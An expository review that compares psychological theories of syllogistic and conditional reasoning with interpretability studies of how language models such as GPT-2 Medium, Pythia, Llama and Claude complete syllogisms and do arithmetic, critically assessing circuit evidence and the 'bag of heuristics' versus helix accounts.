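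| PSYCOP | Apply inference rules | 44 | 85 | 77 |
| Probability heuristics | Copy the least informative quantifier | 52 | 79 | 73 |
| Matching | Copy the quantifier that commits the speaker to the fewest things | 59 | 74 | 71 |

The last column is a poor guide to which theory is best. Judging from the percentages, only about a fifth of the possible answers were common, so a theory that never predicted any answer would score about 80%, more than PSYCOP or mental models. Reading the hits and correct rejections together is more informative. PSYCOP misses more than half of the common answers. The mental model theory predicts nearly all of them, but partly because it predicts too many answers.

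Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concluded that none of the theories was correct, including the mental model theory, which they have long defended. Johnson-Laird was also an author of the studies behind five of the six data sets. They took some precautions, such as asking the theories' proponents to check the predictions. They also tested statistically for publication bias and found no signs of it in any theory's total score, but they did find signs of it in the mental model theory's hits.

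PSYCOP scores low on hits because it predicts which valid conclusions people will miss but not what they will say instead, and 37 of the 64 pairs have no valid conclusion. The comparison also left out Rips's own experiment on syllogisms, because his participants judged conclusions in one fixed order of terms rather than producing their own. A defender can fairly say that PSYCOP lacks a theory of guessing and that adding one would not require giving up the rules.

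The success of verbal models is also a difficulty for Johnson-Laird's theory. Polk and Newell, who proposed verbal models, argued that people can produce the observed answers without searching for counterexamples. Their program builds a model and tries to read off a conclusion that links the end terms. If it fails, it extracts more information from the premises or answers that nothing follows. Its high score suggests that building a model may explain more of people's ordinary performance than testing it against counterexamples does.

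### Belief and the order of terms

The 1983 experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard are the standard evidence that people favour conclusions they believe. One invalid argument had the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises would be true and the conclusion false if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and some other cigarettes were cheap. Few people accepted another argument of the same form, which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people.

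Participants responded to both validity and belief. Evans reports that validity raised acceptance from 71% to 89% when the conclusion was believable and from 10% to 56% when it was not. A believable conclusion therefore raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. A theory needs to explain why belief matters more when the argument is invalid.

Mental models offer a natural explanation. If the first model yields a believable conclusion, people tend to accept it and stop. If the conclusion is unbelievable, they look harder for a counterexample, which every invalid argument has. But this does not explain the gap between 89% and 56%, because a valid argument has no counterexample. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird attribute that gap to caution about unbelievable conclusions. Such caution lies outside the reasoning process, so a rule theorist can also use it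 to explain belief bias. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, by Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, questions the contrast between logic and belief itself, since theories of reasoning based on probability do not need it.

The order of the terms in the premises also affects which conclusion people draw, even with no beliefs involved. Given the premises "Some A are B; all B are C", 15 of 20 participants in a study by Johnson-Laird and Steedman concluded "Some A are C", and only two concluded "Some C are A". Both conclusions are valid, since each means that something is both A and C. Given "All B are A; some C are B", 16 concluded "Some C are A" and one concluded "Some A are C". Psychologists call this the figural effect. Participants drew valid conclusions about 80% of the time when the conclusion followed the favoured order, and about 20% of the time when it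 did not.

"No A are B; some B are C" is a particularly hard case. The valid conclusion is that some C are not A, but the premises lead people toward a conclusion that starts with A. In the pooled experiments, 8% gave the valid conclusion and 53% said that no A are C.

Validity alone cannot explain this, because changing the order of the premises does not change what follows from them. A rule theorist, however, could say that the less favoured answer takes extra work, since PSYCOP has no single rule that turns "Some A are C" into "Some C are A" and must take the first statement apart and put it together again. Psychologists who favour mental models have explained the effect by the order in which information enters working memory, and later by what the sentences mean. The effect constrains accounts of how people store premises and word their answers more than accounts of the inference in between.

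### Fast answers and slow corrections

Dual-process theories divide reasoning into a fast, automatic process (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). On the traditional version, System 1 supplies an answer based on belief or another shortcut, and System 2 may override it by working out what follows from the premises. This fits belief bias well, since people who accept the argument about cigarettes would be keeping the quick answer, while those who reject it would be correcting it.

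The theory leaves open whether System 2 corrects a first answer by applying inference rules, looking for counterexamples or doing something else. In Johnson-Laird's version, System 1 builds a single mental model without using working memory for intermediate steps, while System 2 can compare several models. A defender of mental logic could instead propose that System 2 constructs proofs as PSYCOP does. Evidence that people override a first answer is therefore not evidence for or against rules.

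Quick answers can also be logical. Johnson-Laird and Bara gave people only ten seconds for each pair of premises, and many still drew a valid conclusion when one existed. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticises the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers the other cannot.

Much of the evidence for such "logical intuition" comes from experiments in which people have to ignore logic. For example, participants might read "If a fruit is a lemon, it is sweet. This fruit is a lemon. So it is sweet" and judge only whether the conclusion is believable. They should say no, even though the argument is valid. But people make more mistakes when validity and belief conflict. Many researchers inferred that people register validity quickly and without trying. If so, untrained people might apply something like modus ponens automatically, as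 Braine and O'Brien believe.

Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues (2022), in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, tested whether validity was really responsible. They added arguments that looked strong or weak but settled nothing, which they called pseudovalid and pseudoinvalid. The simplest version of the contrast looks like this:

| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
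| If A then B; A | B | Yes | Valid |
| If A then B; A | Not B | No, the premises rule it out | Invalid |
| If A then B; B | A | Undecided | Pseudovalid |
| If A then B; B | Not A | Undecided | Pseudoinvalid |

If people are sensitive to logic, the difference between the last two rows should not affect them, because the premises leave both conclusions open. In three experiments, with 113, 137 and 254 participants, it did affect them. The first two experiments used the forms in the table, and the third used more complex forms that included modus tollens. In all three, pseudovalidity interfered with judgments of belief as much as real validity did. Ghasemi and colleagues concluded that people make these inferences intuitively, but rely on a surface feature that happens to correlate with validity.

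People often read "if" as "if and only if", and on that reading A follows from B. Defenders of mental logic can therefore reply that the pseudovalid arguments are valid for participants who read "if" this way, and that the same rules could explain both results. The 2022 experiments alone do not rule this out.

Later experiments make the reply less plausible. *The Interaction Between Beliefs and Rules* (Ghasemi, 2024) proposes that people use a matching heuristic, which favours a conclusion whose parts match those in the premises. For example, "B" repeats part of "if A then B", while "not B" does not. *Illusory intuitive inferences* (Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth, 2023) reports four experiments, with 409 participants, that varied how well the parts matched while keeping the logical structure constant. The apparent effect of logic reversed or disappeared. A different reading of "if" cannot explain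 this, because the form of the argument did not change. Teaching people the logic of "if" did not reduce the effect of matching on their intuitive judgments, so someone can evidently learn a rule and still have intuitions that do not come from it.

Evans had found a similar bias in a task invented by Peter Wason. Participants see four cards, including A, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the claim "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, since only an A paired with something other than 3 would refute the claim. Most people choose A, or A and 3. But when the claim is "if there is a G, there is not a 4", most choose G and 4, which is correct. In both cases people favour the cards the claim mentions, and whether this is right depends on the word "not". Rips responded to evidence from this task by arguing that people do not treat it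 as a logic problem. Chater and Oaksford cite this argument as their reason for turning to syllogisms. The argument is harder to make about modus ponens, which is as clear a case of deduction as any.

The findings on matching still concern quick judgments, often of whether a conclusion is believable. They weaken the claim that people apply rules automatically, but they are weak evidence about how people reason when they take time to work out whether an argument is valid. The effects of logic on quick judgments are also limited. In two experiments that compared modus ponens with modus tollens and varied the wording of the conclusions, Ricco, Von Monteza and colleagues (2026) found that logic interfered less with judgments of belief as the inferences became more complex.

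### What brain studies can separate

Goel and Dolan scanned the brains of 14 volunteers while they judged arguments. They reported in 2003 that when people overcame their beliefs and answered correctly, the right lateral prefrontal cortex was active, an area at the front of the brain that researchers associate with monitoring one's own thinking. When people followed their beliefs instead, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex was active, which has a role in emotion. These results support the idea that logic and belief can conflict, and that resolving the conflict takes an additional process. But they do not show how a person arrived at the logical answer, which could have come from a proof or from a counterexample.

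In 2008, Kroger, Johnson-Laird and colleagues tested more directly whether people search for counterexamples. In one problem, a room holds five students, of whom at least three are joggers, at least three are writers and at least three are dancers, and participants had to judge whether someone must be all three. No one has to be, but it takes some thought to find an arrangement that shows this. Only problems of this kind, and not easy inferences from a single premise, activated the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird consider this evidence that people search for counterexamples. However, someone looking for a proof would also have more to do on the difficult problems, so the activity could reflect either search.

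Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, asked whether deduction takes place in the brain's language areas. They located these areas in each participant by comparing activity during sentences and during lists of nonsense words. Then 23 people judged arguments based on modus ponens and modus tollens, half of them with invented words such as "If the tep is ag". Both kinds of argument strongly activated the language areas, since participants had to read the premises. But the harder form did not activate these areas more than the easier one, as it should have if deduction itself used them. The difference was −0.04 on the study's scale of brain response, compared with 1.55 for sentences over nonsense words. A separate network that responds to many demanding tasks showed no difference either, but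 several other frontal and parietal areas did.

They also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Neither could reliably work out who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet they scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes, well above average for their ages. Such brain damage is the closest human equivalent to an ablation, and the scores show that people can do some logical reasoning with very little working language. However, the men did not attempt the verbal arguments, which they could not have understood, and the puzzles require guessing a pattern as well as deduction.

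These results count against any theory that people deduce by manipulating sentences of English. They are also hard to reconcile with Polk and Newell's view that deduction consists mainly of rereading and rephrasing the premises, since harder problems would presumably require more of both. But the rules in mental logic could instead work on abstract symbols that the language areas pass on after reading. Comparing modus tollens with modus ponens would also miss any process that both forms involve equally.

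Kean and colleagues treat the choice between mental models and mental logic as open. They expect reasoning with mental models to involve brain areas for spatial imagery and working memory, and reasoning with rules to involve a more abstract system. Activity in either place would be useful but indirect evidence, because the theories describe a sequence of steps and a brain scan mainly shows where activity differs.

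## A syllogism circuit that works by correcting an error

Kim and colleagues traced the steps a language model takes to complete the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore all A are ...". They posted their paper in 2024 and published it in 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They believed it was the first study of the mechanism behind syllogisms in a language model.

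They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads. GPT-2 small mostly failed the task, and GPT-2 Medium's average accuracy over three sets of prompts was more than five times as high. The main set had 90 prompts with capital letters as terms. An answer counted as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. GPT-2 Medium was correct on 67% of the prompts of this form, where guessing would give 50%.

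### How C overtakes B

The words "A are" occur twice in the prompt, and B follows them the first time. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend to that first B and raise its score. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both starting from 0.) Kim and colleagues call this phase long induction because the heads match the pair "A are" rather than a single token. If nothing counteracted this phase, the model would repeat the first premise.

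Other heads have already processed the second premise by then. In the duplication phase, induction heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend from the second B to the token just after the first B. That token holds information about B, so the heads detect that B has occurred before. In the suppression phase, head 11.10 attends from the position of C to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score. Kim and colleagues checked this by calculating, from the head's weights alone, what it would write after attending to each letter of the alphabet. It strongly lowered the score of whichever letter it attended to.

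In the last phase, heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy C from the second premise to the end of the prompt. Head 19.1 attends mainly to the second B and to A, and works by suppression. The scores in the table are invented, but the heads and their order come from the paper.

| What happens at the end of the prompt | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| Before these heads act | 1 | 1 |
| 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 copy B from the first premise | 5 | 1 |
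| 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy C, along with the signal against B that 11.10 left there | 4 | 5 |
| 19.1 lowers B | 2 | 5 |
| 23.10, in the last layer, raises B again | 3 | 5 |

The third row contains an inference. Kim and colleagues showed that head 11.10 affects the final answer, but they only suppose that later heads carry its signal to the end.

They describe the process as internal error correction. The timing at the end of the prompt supports this, since effects that favour B begin at around layer 10 and effects that favour C at around layer 14. But head 11.10 cannot be responding to the error, because it works at C, before the word "Therefore", and positions in GPT-2 cannot receive information from later ones. It lowers B whether or not B later takes the lead. Head 19.1 works at the end of the prompt, so it could respond to a high score for B. Head 23.10 then raises B in the last layer,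 after the supposed correction. The process looks more like opposing effects being added together than a first answer followed by a check.

### What each intervention isolates

Kim and colleagues found these heads with two kinds of activation patching. In the first, they changed the second B to a new letter, such as D, and restored the original activity of one head at a time. The heads that bring C back depend on the two middle terms being the same. Heads 11.10 and 19.1 stood out. The researchers used path patching to trace 11.10 back to the four induction heads.

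Changing B to D was meant to locate transitive reasoning, the step that links A to C through B. However, the change removes both the logical link and the repetition of a letter, so a head that only detects a repeated letter would stand out just as much as one that uses the link. The inputs to head 11.10 suggest that it only detects repetition, because they come from induction heads, which respond to repetition even in random text.

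The second intervention changed all three letters, as in "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore all D are ...", but still compared the scores of the original C and B. Because the argument keeps the same form, this test detects heads that carry information about particular letters, not heads that respond only to form. Restoring a head that carries C raises the score of C relative to B, and restoring a head that carries B lowers it.

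This test added nine heads to the circuit, all with effects more than two standard deviations above the average. Three copy C and one suppresses B. The other five (9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 17.2 and 23.10) push toward B, so most of the added heads work against the right answer.

### Removing the circuit, and keeping only the circuit

Kim and colleagues found that the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. The logit difference between C and B fell steadily as they ablated the circuit's heads, starting from the last layer. Adding these heads back one by one, with the other heads ablated, fully restored the original difference. Both results held when they used numbers instead of letters and when they reworded "All ... are" as "Each ... is".

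These tests measure an average over prompts, and the model got about a third of the prompts wrong. A circuit can match the average while failing on different prompts from the full model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a large mismatch of this kind for the Mary and John sentences that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Four circuits for that task agreed with the model on at least 97% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. The original 26-head circuit preserved about 96% of the average logit difference but reproduced only 15% of the model's errors. Restoring some of the heads it had left out raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% on a fresh set of prompts.

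GPT-2 small makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of those sentences, so the missing errors hardly affect the average. GPT-2 Medium makes far more mistakes on syllogisms, and nobody has checked whether the syllogism circuit makes the same ones. This is a serious gap for any comparison with people, because psychologists test theories of deduction largely against the errors people make.

### The other valid forms

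Kim and colleagues next tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid even if there are no As, Bs or Cs. Accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.84. The table groups the forms by the order of their terms.

| Order of terms | Example of premises | Accuracy on each form |
|---|---|---|
| B–A, B–C | Some B are A. All B are C. | 0.84, 0.68, 0.53, 0.22 |
| B–A, C–B | All B are A. Some C are B. | 0.68, 0.53, 0.24 |
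| A–B, B–C | All A are B. All B are C. | 0.67, 0.59, 0.43, 0.18 |
| A–B, C–B | All A are B. No C are B. | 0.24, 0.09, 0.08, 0.04 |

The circuit was necessary for ten of the 15 forms and sufficient for five. Kim and colleagues emphasise that it was both necessary and sufficient for every form on which accuracy reached 0.6, and conclude that the model learns a mechanism that transfers between forms. There were four such forms, and none contained "no" or "not". This is weak evidence for a general method of reasoning, since the model scored below chance on eight of the 15 forms.

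In all 15 forms the premises mention B twice and C once, so a model that avoided the repeated letter would get every form right. GPT-2 Medium does not do even that consistently, as the last row of the table shows. When both premises end in B, heads that copy whatever followed "are" have two Bs to copy and no C, which probably explains why the model usually ranks B above C in those forms.

Some of these failures are worse than others. Given "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore no A are ...", the answer B at least repeats a premise. But given "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore no A are ...", the answer B contradicts the first premise, and the model still scored B above C on 92% of prompts. This would be hard to reconcile with any rule that uses the meanings of "all" and "no".

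### Believable and unbelievable premises

Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words to test whether content matters. They took sentences of the form "A are B" from a database of common knowledge and chained them into syllogisms. One set had true premises, like "All men are humans. All humans are mortal". The other had false ones, like "All pilots are people. All people are blond".

The circuit Kim and colleagues had found with letters was necessary for both sets, since removing it lowered the logit difference. It was sufficient only for the believable set. On the unbelievable set, the circuit alone did not restore the logit difference to the full model's level. They suggest that other heads, which encode world knowledge, contaminate the reasoning.

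That explanation does not fit the result very well. If the other heads mainly pushed the model toward believable answers, such as "all pilots are people", averaging them out should have helped "blond". Instead, the circuit did worse without them, so on balance they helped the model reach the unbelievable conclusion. They may have done something the circuit for letters does not do, such as handling the words themselves.

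In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested contamination more directly by changing only the subject of the syllogism, A, which should not affect the choice between B and C. The logit difference fell by 0.66 on average with words, while the average change with letters was 0.00. They report the drop for words as about 300% of the original logit difference. This implies that the original was only about 0.22, so the model barely favoured the right word even before the subject was changed.

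The effects also varied a lot around these averages, with a spread of 1.27 for words and 0.64 for letters. Although the average for letters was 0.00, changing the letter did affect individual prompts, in both directions, so the process depends somewhat on which letters are used. The contrast between words and letters still supports the claim that content affects the model more when the terms mean something. It does not show that belief is responsible, because a new subject also creates unfamiliar pairs of words.

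### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019, so it matters whether the same mechanism appears in later models. Kim and colleagues repeated the patching on other sizes of GPT-2 and on three other families. These are their accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Letters | Believable | Unbelievable | Pattern of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 | 2 | 2 | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 12 | 21 | Erratic |
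| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 31 | 43 | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 81 | 70 | Like GPT-2 Medium |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 | Variant |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 | Variant |

In the Qwen models, the suppression head works at the end of the prompt instead of at C. There it could respond to a high score for B, so "error correction" may describe Qwen better than GPT-2 Medium. Pythia-1B had the suppression pattern but still chose B on 70% of the prompts with letters, so the pattern does not guarantee the right answer. The Pythia models from 160M upward did better on unbelievable arguments than on believable ones, the reverse of belief bias.

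There is less evidence for these models than for GPT-2 Medium. It comes from patching and from the weights of a suppression head that Kim and colleagues chose by hand for each model, not from the ablation tests. They also found that more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways, in larger GPT-2 models.

Later work on larger models describes logical reasoning differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". Accuracy ranged from 64% to 87% when the facts came first. The models processed the facts mainly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the expression came before the facts. Chen and colleagues do not describe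 the models proposing one candidate answer and then suppressing it, but their problems have no middle term to repeat, so the two findings are compatible.

Content still affects newer models' answers. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models tested showed belief bias. This behavioural finding does not establish that suppression produces the answers.

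### Suppression in tasks that have nothing to do with logic

Researchers had found circuits with opposing heads before anyone looked for them in syllogisms. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John by finding the names, removing the repeated one (John) and outputting the other. One group of heads steers the name-copying heads away from John, so that they copy Mary. Two other heads lower the score of Mary, even though it is the right answer. They guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

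*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of those two heads does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. The head lowers a copied word's score even when the word is correct, but it improves predictions overall because naive copying is often wrong.

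Head 11.10 in the syllogism circuit has a similar effect on the letters it attends to, but its trigger seems to be different. A copy suppression head responds to a word that the model is about to predict, whereas Kim and colleagues trace the input of 11.10 to heads that detect repetition. (GPT-2 small has a suppression head that is also numbered 11.10, but it belongs to a different model.)

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) also studied GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, so the heads they found can be matched with those in the syllogism circuit. Head 19.1 was the most important for the sentences about names, where it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score. The four induction heads that mark B as repeated also help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Nine of the 14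 heads in the syllogism circuit recur in the circuits that Merullo and colleagues traced for names, colours or years.

This is good evidence that most of the circuit consists of general tools for copying and avoiding repetition. A head that does the same job for names and for syllogisms is not itself a rule of logic. The model may still combine such heads in a way that amounts to a rule, just as people who reason with rules also use general-purpose memory.

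Suppression alone can also improve accuracy substantially. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium lists of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model answered correctly 49.6% of the time. When they forced head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the head did not work this out itself.

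Later studies complicate the simple descriptions of these circuits. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to the prompt so that both names occurred twice. Removing repeated names would then leave no answer, yet GPT-2 small still favoured the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit alone did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which gave away the answer by cutting off information about every repeated name except the wrong one. The same could happen in a syllogism, where ablation might leave the circuit with little information beyond B's repetition.

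*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly notes that circuits often break when the wording changes slightly, while their components recur across tasks. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a suppression head and a copying head running in parallel in a small network that sorts lists. The suppression head cannot receive the copying head's output, so it cannot be correcting that head's errors.

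Suppression also appears later in training than copying, at least for names. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training and found a period when the models favoured the repeated name. In the 160M model, accuracy fell to 32%. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at that point, and giving the early model the head's final weights moved its logit difference 35% of the way to its final value. By the end of training this head works well on names, but Pythia-160M still chose B on all the syllogisms with letters, so a suppression head is not enough if the prompt does not engage it.

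### What a choice between B and C can show

The score that Kim and colleagues use ignores every answer except B and C, so it can improve while C remains an unlikely answer.

The experiments on names show how much this can matter. At the low point in training, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Because both were improbable, Dahiya and Blondin added a stricter measure that required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on the repeated one. When they removed the effect of the copying heads, the right name gained on the repeated name in all four models they tested, but the gain on the stricter measure was statistically clear in only two.

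A similar check for syllogisms would compare C with A and with a letter that does not appear in the prompt. Without it, 67% accuracy shows only that the model usually ranked C above B, not that it would have answered C if any answer were allowed. In the experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled, people had the harder task of drawing their own conclusions, and they still usually gave a valid one for these premises.

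### The contrast with human experts

Kim and colleagues contrast the circuit with human experts, whose reasoning they describe as the systematic application of abstract logical primitives and inference rules. They tested no people and cite no study of experts to support this description, so they are comparing GPT-2 Medium with logic as textbooks present it.

The two features they emphasise, error correction and the influence of belief, do not distinguish the model from people in general either. Belief also affects untrained people's judgments, and dual-process theories describe people as overriding a quick first answer.

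The model's failures on other forms are better evidence that it lacks general rules, especially when it favours an answer that contradicts a premise. But these failures come from a weak model. Llama and Qwen got every syllogism with letters right, though Kim and colleagues report their accuracy only on the "all, all, therefore all" form.

The account of the circuit is also incomplete, because it explains why the model doesn't output B better than it explains why the model outputs C. Three heads copy C to the end of the prompt, but it is unclear what directs them to C. They might follow the link from A through B, as a rule would require, or they might attend to the letter that occurs only once. Changing all three letters cannot distinguish between these explanations, because C stays in the same position and the heads attend to much the same places as before.

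## Arithmetic explained as many heuristics or as an algorithm

Arithmetic is the best-studied case in which researchers have explained the same behaviour both as a collection of heuristics and as an algorithm, sometimes in the same models. However, adding 36 and 59 is not deduction, because no conclusion follows from premises by form and the answer depends on which numbers the symbols stand for.

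### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a robust algorithm, like the column addition that children learn, or by recalling memorised answers, and concluded that they do neither. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Llama treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step.

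Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough. A neuron is one unit of an MLP that becomes active on certain inputs and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, which can raise the logits of particular tokens.

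Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder. The prompt "226 - 68 =" fits several patterns, and the small boosts to the correct answer's logit add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

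Here is an invented example with three neurons, each of which adds 2 to the logits of the numbers that fit its pattern:

| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Only 158 fits all three patterns, though each pattern also fits other numbers. Without the last neuron, every number from 150 to 160 would score the same.

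The researchers matched a neuron to a heuristic if the inputs that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs the heuristic should cover. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. That figure depends on a list of patterns they drew up after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model.

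The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. The researchers also removed neurons separately for each prompt, taking them only from heuristics that the prompt fit. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested, so they found no sign that the model had used a different method earlier.

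They expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. But the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, and those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less in total. This comparison used only 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts, and the difference was small.

### Addition as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of the third. As a number grows, part of the model activity that represents it increases linearly, while other parts repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the representation a generalised helix, because a point that circles while it rises traces a helix.

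Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. An example is 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees (the same place as 6) and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

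The circle with period 100 already gives 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away, so a little noise could produce the wrong number. They are 36 degrees away on the circle with period 10, and 180 degrees away on the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the "Clock" algorithm, a name taken from work on much smaller networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

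To test this, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the model's own activity for the right one, which raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Patching in a helix fitted to that activity raised it by 7.21. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. They also replaced the activity of important neurons with periodic formulas, which kept about 75% of the performance from the neurons' real activity.

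Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence of what goes into the addition and what comes out, but much less evidence of whether a single operation connects the two or many neurons each handle a few cases. The identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b) would produce the sum's position on a circle, but they could not find the model computing it. They accept that the Clock may be one method among several.

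### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, in work published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of more interpretable units called features, and traced how the features affect one another. One path estimates the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. A parallel path determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

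The last-digit path relies on features for particular pairs of digits, like entries in an addition table. A network of this kind needs some such intermediate step because no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the separate digits. A feature adds up evidence from its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose one feature were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two problems contain the same four digits as the last two, so the evidence for each set must add up to the same total. But that total would have to be above zero for the first two problems and zero or below for the last two, which is impossible.

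When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", Claude answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The two paths seem to be separable, although the addition table does not predict every result.

In a companion article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. For example, it helps Claude predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When they swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. A step that works in such different texts is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole process as "several intermediate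 heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

### The same neurons under two descriptions

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) best connects the heuristic and algorithmic accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%. Each of the 28 becomes active at regular intervals as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle, where one full turn equals that period.

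On its own, a neuron with period 10 looks like one of Nikankin's remainder heuristics, but it looks like part of a clock when considered with the others in its group. Two of the neurons separate odd sums from even ones, and removing only those two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

Llama also uses these neurons for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from "6+8=" into another question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They could also steer answers by setting the positions on the circles directly, but only after making the signal ten times as strong, so other activity probably carries part of the answer.

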